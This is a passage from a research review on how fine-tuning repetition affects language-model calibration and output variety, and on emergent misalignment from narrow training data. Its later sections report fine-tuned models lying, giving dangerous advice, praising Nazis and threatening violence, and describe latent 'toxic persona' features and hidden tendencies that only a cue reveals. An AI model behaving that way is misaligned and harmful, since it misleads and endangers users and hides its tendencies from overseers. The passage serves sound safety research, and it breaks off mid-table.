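A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model gets 71 answers right, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.71, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) instead uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining outputs improves as the tester discards the least confident ones first. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

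### Token probabilities, answers and words

"Confidence" can mean the probability of the next token, the probability that an answer is right, or what the model writes about its own certainty. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Its confidence in the first token would then be low, even though its confidence in the answer was high. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence in an answer by sampling 50 responses, grouping them by meaning, and taking the share in the largest group.

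A model can express doubt in words while assigning high probability to those words. For example, a model that has memorized 100 replies beginning "I'm not certain about this" may give each word of that phrase a probability of 0.999.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared base models with their assistant versions on multiple-choice tests. They computed one ECE from the probabilities the model assigned to the options and another from the percentage it wrote when asked how likely its answer was to be right. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after assistant training.

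| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE, probabilities | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2%, 82.2% | 49.2%, 90.4% | 0.080, 0.085 | 0.330, 0.085 |
| MMLU | 64.1%, 68.4% | 48.2%, 91.8% | 0.005, 0.059 | 0.166, 0.237 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8%, 75.9% | 46.8%, 91.1% | 0.077, 0.115 | 0.240, 0.159 |

The assistant's average stated confidence was about 91% on all three tests, although its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Training seems to have replaced one habitual number with another, and the stated ECE improved where the new number happened to be closer to the actual accuracy. These are averages, so the assistant may still distinguish easy from hard questions within a test.

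Where an answer appears in a conversation also affects a model's confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six assistant models a question with an answer and asked how sure they were that it was correct. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", and 27 when the models chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

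Both studies used finished assistants. Developers often train these with reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning, so the results can't show what repetition does.

### Why training keeps raising confidence

The standard training loss is called cross-entropy. Let $z_j$ be the model's raw score for token $j$ and $p_j$ the resulting probability. The slope of one token's loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - 1 \ \text{ for the reference token}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \ \text{ for every other token}$$

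Each update moves the scores against this slope, raising the reference token's score and lowering all the others. The push on the reference token is 0.1 when its probability is 0.9, and 0.01 when its probability is 0.99. The push shrinks but never reaches zero or reverses, even if the model already ranks every reference token first.

When a model trains on plenty of fresh data, each example raises the probability of its own wording, and examples with different wording offset that increase. If 60% of replies to a certain kind of question begin with "The" and 40% with "In", these effects balance when "The" has a probability of 0.6, which is the calibrated value. When the same few replies recur until the model recognizes each prompt, nothing offsets the increase. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason a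 model can keep one valid route to the answer while every other valid route becomes improbable.

Training with cross-entropy loss does not by itself make a model poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated exactly when adjusting the probability of its favored answer, based only on its confidence in that answer, could not lower its loss on new data. A base model has a low loss on new text, so it should be close to calibrated, and they found that base models usually were when they answered without first reasoning at length. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a fine-tuned version were better calibrated than one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. But many epochs on a small dataset lower the training loss while raising the loss on new data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect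 a model trained this way to stay calibrated.

### Epoch 3 against epoch 10

Ruan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on repetition. They define over-memorization as when a model has memorized its training data excessively and gives reference solutions a high perplexity, but still answers test questions accurately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100,000 math problems with worked solutions and compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10. Perplexity on the solutions to GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, was about 4.5 times as high at epoch 10 as at epoch 3.

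| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| MATH accuracy | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| Average of six off-distribution tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K with an added opening phrase | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| ECE | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Variety of wording across samples | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Variety of meaning across samples | 9.1 | 6.6 |

To calculate the ECE, the team treated the average token probability over a whole solution as the model's confidence and compared it with whether the final answer was right. Many tokens in a solution are easy to predict, such as numbers copied from the question, so this average can be high even when the answer is doubtful. Some of the 0.145 ECE at epoch 3 may therefore come from the way confidence was measured. The rise to 0.204 is better evidence of overconfidence, and most of the later checkpoint's solutions had a confidence above 0.9.

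About half of the off-distribution decline comes from one test, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so both checkpoints must often have failed to give a usable choice. The later checkpoint may have followed the format of the training solutions more closely, in which case it failed the changed-format test. The average on the other five tests fell only from 68.6% to 67.4%, and the later checkpoint did better on one of them, Minerva.

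The opening phrases were neutral, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." On average, adding one lowered the earlier checkpoint's score by 1.5 points and the later one's by 4.0. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The later checkpoint did worse with all four phrases, which suggests a real but small effect. Such a phrase should hardly affect the score of a model that had learned how to solve the problems.

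These results are a reason for caution about repetition, but they come from much more training than a small dataset usually gets. With batches of 128, ten epochs on 100,000 examples take about 7,800 updates, whereas LIMA was trained for 480. Even the epoch 3 checkpoint had received about 2,300. With 5,000 and 30,000 examples, Ruan and colleagues also saw perplexity rise while accuracy held steady, but they made the comparisons in the table only with 100,000.

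### Evidence from small datasets

In one run, they trained the same model on a very small dataset of 300 GPQA questions and tested it on the rest.

| Epoch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.80 | 4.51 | 7.47 | 14.77 | 30.08 | 40.53 |
| Accuracy | 5.4% | 21.6% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 25.0% |

Ruan and colleagues cite this as another case of steady accuracy despite rising perplexity. But GPQA questions have four options, and the model never did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Before training it scored well below chance, presumably because it often failed to choose an option, and the 300 examples seem to have taught it mainly to give an answer in the right form. The run shows how quickly perplexity can rise on a small dataset, but not whether an ability survives, because the model had no measurable ability on these questions to begin with.

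*Confident in a Confidence Score* is more informative about small datasets. It tested 12 ways of computing confidence with six models on translation, question answering and mathematics, varying the training set from 100 to 2,000 examples and training for up to 10 epochs. In the main comparison, which stopped training early, fine-tuning worsened the prediction-rejection ratio in 112 of 216 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and improved it in 104 (47 statistically significant). One more epoch could lower the ratio by as much as 0.29.

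This is compatible with Ruan and colleagues' results, because the two studies measure different things. Repetition can make a model more confident in all its answers while it still ranks the right ones above the wrong ones. But the ranking can also get worse. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that confidence depended partly on how closely an output resembled the training data, regardless of the output's quality. A model that had learned a template would behave this way.

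In an extreme case, the ranking disappears. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that many assistant models put nearly all their probability on one option in multiple-choice tests, so their confidence is almost the same on every question. The Mistral models were an exception.

### When extra attempts stop helping

Variety matters when someone samples several answers and can check which one is right. The usual measure is pass@N, the share of problems solved in at least one of $N$ attempts. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 mathematics problems to give answers without written reasoning.

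| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Chen and colleagues explain this with a test of two problems. One model puts all its probability on a single answer to each problem and is right about one, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Another gives the right answer to each problem a probability of 0.1, so on average it scores 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty. Training that raises confidence can therefore improve the first attempt while making later ones useless.

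Kopiczko and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, since more epochs on fewer examples greatly raised pass@N. The table shows averages over their three reasoning tests, with 16 attempts per problem on AIME and four on GPQA.

| Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 63.8% | 62.8% | 50.3% |
| 16 | 68.5% | 70.9% | 50.7% |
| 32 | 73.7% | 61.6% | 49.7% |
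| 128 | 71.5% | 61.4% | 37.6% |

Both results can hold because pass@N depends on how many attempts are good as well as how much they differ. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished only about a quarter of its responses, so most of its attempts were wasted however varied they were. Repetition taught it to finish, which raised pass@N more than any loss of variety lowered it.

Response length also affects how much variety is lost. If each favored token has a probability of 0.999, a three-token answer comes out the same 99.7% of the time. A 10,000-token chain of thought departs from the favored token about ten times, and any of those departures can lead to a different answer. When Chen and colleagues trained on written solutions instead of answers alone, pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, and was 60.9% after five.

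Kopiczko and colleagues' models show signs of lost variety once the gain from finishing more responses had run out. Between 16 and 32 epochs, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but its pass@N fell by 9.3. The pattern isn't consistent, because from 32 to 128 epochs its accuracy fell by a further 5.8 points while pass@N hardly changed.

### Too much entropy or too little

Entropy calibration applies the idea of calibration to whole texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model calibrated in this sense if its entropy on text it generates equals its loss on human text:

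$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim \hat p}\big[-\log \hat p(\hat y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\big[-\log \hat p(y)\big]$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model and $p^*$ the source of human text. The left side is the model's entropy, or its uncertainty as it generates text, and the right side is its loss when predicting human text. Base models have too much entropy, and the excess grows with the length of the text because small errors accumulate and produce contexts unlike the training data. Assistant training lowers entropy but raises the loss, and the largest assistants in the study ended up with too little entropy.

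Cao and colleagues didn't vary the number of fine-tuning epochs, but in Kopiczko and colleagues' runs, repetition changed the model in the same direction. It raised the loss on validation responses and lowered the entropy of the model's predictions on them. For a base model that starts with too much entropy, some of this drop in entropy may be an improvement. That could be one reason early repetition helps a model finish long responses, while further repetition makes it overconfident.

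Low-entropy predictions usually make text repetitive, but hyperfitted models seldom loop despite their low entropy, because their training also changes which words rank first. Varied wording within each text does not guarantee variety between texts. Proskurina and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer on CommonsenseQA, matched them for length, and considered only questions on which the base model and the assistant model chose the same option. For Mistral and Llama, the assistant model's explanations used more distinct word pairs but resembled one another more. A developer who reads only one response per prompt could therefore notice the more varied wording but miss the loss of variety between responses.

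Length can also distort comparisons of variety. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) note that assistants tend to write longer responses, which reuse more words and so look less varied. After controlling for length, they found that uncertainty about tokens corresponded much more closely to differences in meaning in fine-tuned models than in base models. Fine-tuning may therefore remove mainly variation that doesn't change the meaning. Ruan and colleagues' comparison is less open to this objection because their measure of wording adjusts for length and the later checkpoint also gained less from extra attempts.

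### Choosing, merging and reweighting

Ruan and colleagues tested how the rule for choosing a checkpoint affects accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar problems. They used LoRA and PiSSA, a variant that starts its small matrices from the main components of the original weights. (These off-distribution averages are on a different scale from the earlier ones.)

| Method | Checkpoint chosen by | Epoch | Familiar tests | Off-distribution tests |
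|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 51.70% | 70.56% |
| LoRA | Validation accuracy | 9 | 53.00% | 67.88% |
| LoRA | Off-distribution accuracy | 1 | 51.25% | 71.32% |
| PiSSA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 48.45% | 65.46% |
| PiSSA | Validation accuracy | 10 | 51.40% | 65.52% |
| PiSSA | Off-distribution accuracy | 1 | 48.55% | 68.04% |

Choosing the checkpoint by accuracy gained 1.3 points on familiar tests and lost 2.7 on unfamiliar ones with LoRA, but with PiSSA it gained 3 points and lost nothing. Perplexity is therefore not a reliable guide to performance on unfamiliar tests either. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs, or the most accurate checkpoint whose perplexity stays within a set range. That advice suits their large dataset, but on 300 examples, four epochs with batches of 128 would be only 12 updates.

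Averaging the weights from epochs 3 and 10, without further training, produced a model that scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the six off-distribution tests, better than either checkpoint.

The paper's other remedy multiplies each token's loss by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. At a probability of 0.99, this weakens the push towards higher confidence by a factor of 50 to 100. After ten epochs, perplexity was less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning, and off-distribution accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 58.1%. Merging two checkpoints trained this way raised that accuracy to 62.5%. The paper gives no ECE for any of these models, so it is unknown whether the remedies restore calibration.

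Label smoothing addresses calibration more directly. It sets the reference token's target probability below 1, such as 0.9, and spreads the rest over the other tokens, so training lowers the reference token's probability whenever it exceeds the target. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that this reduced calibration error on MMLU with a negligible loss of accuracy, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same on tests in several languages.

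Chen and colleagues change the loss so that it rewards success in at least one of $N$ attempts:

$$L_N = -\log\big(1 - (1 - p)^N\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the whole correct answer. Once $p$ is well above $1/N$, training barely raises it further, so the model stops gaining confidence on problems it can already solve with repeated attempts. With written solutions and $N = 64$, five epochs gave a pass@64 of 64.3%, compared with 60.9% for the ordinary loss, but pass@1 was lower, at 7.8% compared with 9.9%. A developer who will show users a single answer would be better off with the ordinary loss.

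### What temperature can repair

Temperature scaling takes less compute because it doesn't change the weights. The developer sets the temperature to the value that minimizes the loss on held-out data. The model in the earlier example picks the right one of two options 80% of the time, with a confidence of 0.99. A temperature of about 3.3 lowers its confidence to 0.8, which matches its accuracy, so its ECE falls to zero.

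Temperature scaling works when the model is overconfident to the same degree everywhere. It can't separate right answers from wrong ones that had the same confidence, because it lowers both equally, for example from 0.99 to 0.8. It can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose the model is right on 95% of history questions and 60% of drug questions, always with a confidence of 0.99. A temperature fitted to an equal mixture gives every answer a confidence of 0.775. The ECE on the mixture is zero, yet the model is underconfident about history and overconfident about drugs, by 17.5 points each. A developer who fits the temperature only to prompts like the training data would leave the model even more overconfident about drugs.

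A higher temperature doesn't bring back useful variety either. Ruan and colleagues sampled from the epoch 10 checkpoint at temperatures from 1.0 to 2.0 and had a separate model pick the best response. The checkpoint still did worse than the one from epoch 3, especially with many samples. Raising the temperature makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones, and it can't move a good alternative back above bad ones that training has made more likely. In principle, a temperature applied to whole texts instead of single tokens could correct a model's entropy without raising its loss, but Cao and colleagues point out that computing it would require summing over every possible text.

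Temperature scaling also doesn't correct the confidence a model states in writing. If a model writes "91%" for almost every answer, making that number less probable doesn't make it more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating reduced overconfidence without retraining.

### A tendency without a signal

An over-trained model can therefore keep a useful tendency but lose the ability to signal when that tendency doesn't apply. For example, a model trained heavily on worked solutions may still solve new word problems but write an equally confident solution when a problem is missing a number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A developer who chooses checkpoints by accuracy would therefore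 not notice this loss.

The risk is greater when the tendency is itself about uncertainty. The model trained on 100 history replies needs some cue for when to admit it doesn't know. If its confidence is much lower on questions it can't answer, training can tie the admission to that difference. If repetition makes its confidence about 0.99 on every question, the best remaining cue may be the question's surface features, such as its wording. Information about uncertainty could remain inside the model even when the output probabilities no longer reflect it, so uniform confidence is a warning sign that the trait is a template, but doesn't prove it.

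A developer could check this by giving the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 15 the same mix of answerable and unanswerable drug questions in two rounds. In the first, the prompt would demand a bare answer, and the developer would sample 20 responses to each question and record how often they agree. In the second, the model would reply freely, and the developer would record whether it admits uncertainty. If agreement is equally high on both kinds of question at epoch 15 but not at epoch 3, agreement no longer indicates whether the later checkpoint can answer a question. If that checkpoint also admits uncertainty equally often on both kinds, it is reproducing the trait's wording without applying it selectively.

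## Traits that spread from narrow training data

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in ways that appear nowhere in the training data. The model seems to have learned more than the wording of its examples, and this is the strongest evidence that narrow data can change a general tendency. But most of the experiments used around 6,000 examples and a single epoch, so they are only indirect evidence about the effects of repetition.

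### Insecure code and its side effects

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it praising Nazis, lying about factual questions and giving dangerous medical advice. The model can't have recited these answers, because the training responses contained only code. A model fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect, so learning to write programs doesn't explain it.

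The effect sometimes passes the changed-format and changed-subject tests together. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the best-known misalignment rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because they gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own replication with GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The size of the effect also varied by question. When asked for its wish, the insecure-code model had an average alignment score of 66 out of 100, compared with 98 for the secure-code model. When a user said they were bored, the scores were 95 and 97.

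### How common the effect is

The broadest survey so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 flawed datasets for one epoch, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows a behavior at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, their score is the rise as a share of the room that was left:

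$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, the score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, between 0.197 and 0.306 for five other models, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts but good responses. These controls scored close to zero, so the bad content of the responses matters, not just the fine-tuning.

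Ministral lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided the effect because LoRA changed only part of its unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset was run only once.

It is unclear whether traits spread more readily in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models with up to 671 billion parameters and found that model size correlated with the strength of the effect, at 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for bad medical advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship among models with up to 70 billion parameters, and their most affected model was fairly small. For insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect only above roughly 200 billion parameters. A threshold near that size could reconcile the two studies' results for code, but it would not reconcile their results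 for medical advice.

Harmless training data can also have broad effects. Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a model can generalize oddly from facts that are individually innocuous but together imply a persona, and they called this "weird generalization". *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes unexpected generalization in Qwen3-14B. The training data only paired numbers with cities. For example, the answer to a request for a place related to the number 91 was "Danzig", the German name for Gdańsk. After training, the model volunteered German nationalism and talk of the imperial and Nazi eras, although the data contained no nationalist text.

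This example is striking because one-word answers offer almost no style to copy. But it doesn't show that the model acquired a nationalist's outlook, since the model may only have become more likely to bring up German history. Training another model on the same pairs with modern Polish names, then asking both models about politics unrelated to Germany, would help distinguish these possibilities.

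### Four explanations

Researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects. Fine-tuning may change the model's disposition, so that it tends to harm people instead of helping them. It may select a persona, a character the model learned to imitate from its pretraining text. It may erode the earlier training that made the model a safe assistant. Or the style of the training responses may carry over to other contexts and look like malice.

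Training could select a persona and still change the model's disposition, because a model that plays a villain in every context behaves as a villain would. Erosion and leakage would have more distinctive effects. If earlier safety training has eroded, the model should refuse fewer harmful requests, and a model that never had safety training should change little. If style is leaking from the training data, the misbehavior should appear only on prompts that resemble that data, and it shouldn't appear at all when the data contains no responses to copy.

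### Evidence on erosion

Narrow fine-tuning barely changes how often these models refuse harmful requests. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, GPT-4o refused 98.1% of the harmful requests in a standard test after training on insecure code and 99.0% after training on secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also found no strong change on the same test after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. The models still refuse harmful requests but give harmful answers to innocent ones, which is not what one would expect from a general loss of safety training.

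Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the other prediction in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, one of which had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. They used 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. With batches of 64, one epoch takes 94 updates. Both versions became misaligned to a similar degree. Before fine-tuning, the version without safety training gave bad answers 7% of the time on the same evaluation, but only on a few narrow subjects.

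Erosion may still contribute. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with their pretrained ancestors, question by question, and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between their harmlessness scores. A correlation would be expected if fine-tuning uncovered old habits, but this one accounts for only 9% of the variance, and a question that invites a harmful answer would lower both scores whatever the cause. The paper's more telling result is that training on the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions on a forum caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers caused some too.

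Ordinary fine-tuning can do some damage to alignment by itself. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), which suggests that the training erodes existing alignment. Yet initial alignment didn't predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions of a model (−0.15, not significant). Erosion seems to explain part of the effect of both kinds of training, but little of the difference between them.

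### Evidence on leaking style

The style of the training data does spread to unrelated prompts. When asked for help with a hangover, one of Wang and colleagues' models replied with a Python function that processes a list of ingredients. The researchers classed such replies as off-topic and sampled again, so that their misalignment score counted only real answers.

Their experiments with reinforcement learning are harder to explain by leakage. In this kind of training, the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them, so the model has no reference text to imitate. The team rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or for inaccurate advice, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions in many of the settings. Because a grade carries far less information than a written response, this result suggests that the model could already represent broad misalignment.

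The reasoning traces support the same conclusion. Before this training, o3-mini's traces often included reminders that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, they sometimes named another character, such as a "bad boy persona", and the model answered in that role.

### A persona already in the model

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into many directions, or features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from text like that used in pretraining. They compared the activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. To see which of these changed behavior, they added each one to the original model's activity and subtracted it from that of the misaligned models.

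The strongest feature, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features represent sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

Because the team selected features for their effect on misalignment, the size of that effect is weaker evidence than it looks. A measurement on the original model, before any fine-tuning, is less open to this objection. When the researchers switched on the toxic persona feature, the model's loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Strengthening this one existing feature therefore makes bad advice easier to predict, so fine-tuning on bad car advice can reduce the loss by strengthening it. Doing so also brings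 in the persona's opinions about crime and power, which are unrelated to cars.

This result is consistent with the worked example of a trait and a format, where the stronger feature gets more of the credit. In a large pretrained model, "a character who gives harmful answers" may already be a strong feature, while the model may have to build "harmful answers about cars only".

### Why the broad solution wins

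Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this idea by comparing a model that is misaligned in general with one misaligned only in the trained subject. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. This fits the argument that training leaves a model close to where it started, since a general solution that is already partly in place needs a smaller change.

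Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a different path through training would lead to a narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with learning rates that decayed smoothly, decayed and restarted, or rose and fell in cycles. They compared every pair of runs to see whether one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on unrelated questions than the other. In some pairs one did, but the differences were small and shrank steadily as the team added test questions, as chance differences would. No schedule they tried taught the financial advice without the broader misbehavior.

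In most of their runs, across several datasets and models, misalignment grew as training loss fell. Comparisons between models are therefore hard to interpret unless the models have learned the narrow task equally well. Domingues and colleagues trained all eight of their models at the same learning rate, so some of the differences in susceptibility may only reflect how much each model learned.

The team also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The more a test prompt's activity had overlapped with that of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar its shift was, at least at the last token of the prompt. The worked example similarly assumes that training on one prompt affects another in proportion to their overlap.

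### Misalignment after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the narrow task and the broad trait often don't appear together, as they should if both come from the same change. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separately on secure code, for one epoch of 43 updates with batches of 128. Then they had each model complete 240 sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, and that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code.

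A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard in both runs. Three other models, all base models without assistant training, met it in one run. For each of the seven affected runs, the researchers found the latest saved checkpoint with no significant difference between the two versions and measured how much of the final skill at writing insecure code the model already had.

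| Model | Run | Last safe update | Examples seen by then | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |

Stopping at the safe checkpoint kept 93% of task performance on average. The procedure is a little lenient, because a checkpoint counts as safe if the test fails to detect a difference, and searching for the latest such checkpoint makes it more likely that one passes by chance. The two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs are the most convincing. In the first, the gap stayed near zero through update 8 and then widened sharply.

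"Overtrained" here means trained past the point where the task is nearly learned. No example appeared twice, and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed its last safe checkpoint after seeing less than a fifth of the data. But a thousand different insecure programs all show the same kind of behavior, so new examples may strengthen the shared trait much as repeated ones would, with less memorization of wording. A direct test would compare this run with one that trains on about 340 of the examples for 16 epochs, which shows the model almost the same total number of examples, counting repeats.

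Training on bad medical advice produced a different pattern. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 39% of the fall in training loss, and none had a checkpoint that avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of that fall. This is partly because the test sentences include questions about safety and harm, which overlap with reckless medical advice. Truthfulness is further from the training task and declined later. It fell in seven models, four of which had a checkpoint that avoided the decline while keeping at least 90% of the fall in loss.

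These results can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues' finding that misalignment follows training loss. A model's measured skill at writing insecure code can reach its maximum while the loss keeps falling, because the model is still becoming more confident. Misalignment appears in DeepSeek-V3.1 during this stretch. Zhang and colleagues also worked mostly with bad advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein found no long safe period for bad advice either.

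OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives users no intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. This kept 97.7% of task performance and shrank the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56. They suggest that slower training may help a model find a narrower solution. Given the experiments with learning-rate schedules, a simpler explanation is that the model followed the same training trajectory but didn't get as far.

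Early stopping may also hide a trait without preventing it. The team gave the stopped models system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that described the assistant as evil, malicious or a writer of insecure code. With these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43% to 48% misaligned completions, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and far above the secure-code version's 21% to 27%, so the tendency was present but rarely visible. Under the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned completions, closer to its secure-code version's 36% than to its fully trained version's 74%, suggesting that the tendency had mostly not formed.

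### Traces on unrelated text

A hidden tendency may still be visible in a model's internal activity. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Six were emergently misaligned, and most of the rest had learned false facts from invented documents. The team ran each model and the version from before fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens.

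This average reflected the fine-tuning data, even though the web text was unrelated. Amplifying it made a model trained on risky financial advice answer a request for a clean joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks. A GPT-5 agent that could see such outputs and send the models five queries identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning 91% of the time. An agent that could only chat with the models did so 39% of the time, even with 50 queries.

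Minder and colleagues regard the trace as a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a subject, the model can reduce its loss by favoring that subject whatever the prompt. To test this, they removed the trace from three small models trained on false facts. This raised loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models and lowered it on ordinary text in two. Chat training on varied data leaves little or no trace.

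The trace is mixed evidence on whether training instills a disposition or a template. It is active on any text, so it is not tied to the layout of a prompt. But a constant bias toward finance is unlike a character trait, which should appear in some situations and not in others. Some of the breadth of emergent misalignment could come from such a bias.

Adding unrelated text to the training data reduced the trace. With 40,000 documents about false facts, even 4,000 pieces of web text made a clear difference, and 80,000 brought the amplified outputs close to normal. The added text also weakened belief in the false facts in one of the three models. The team didn't test this on misaligned models, where mixing has less reassuring results.

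### Misbehavior that needs a cue

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixes of flawed and sound examples, always 6,000 in total. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were flawed. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% were flawed, although the model still passed every test question.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for one epoch on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked the models the usual questions, first with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over at least three training runs.

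| Insecure code in the mixture | Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
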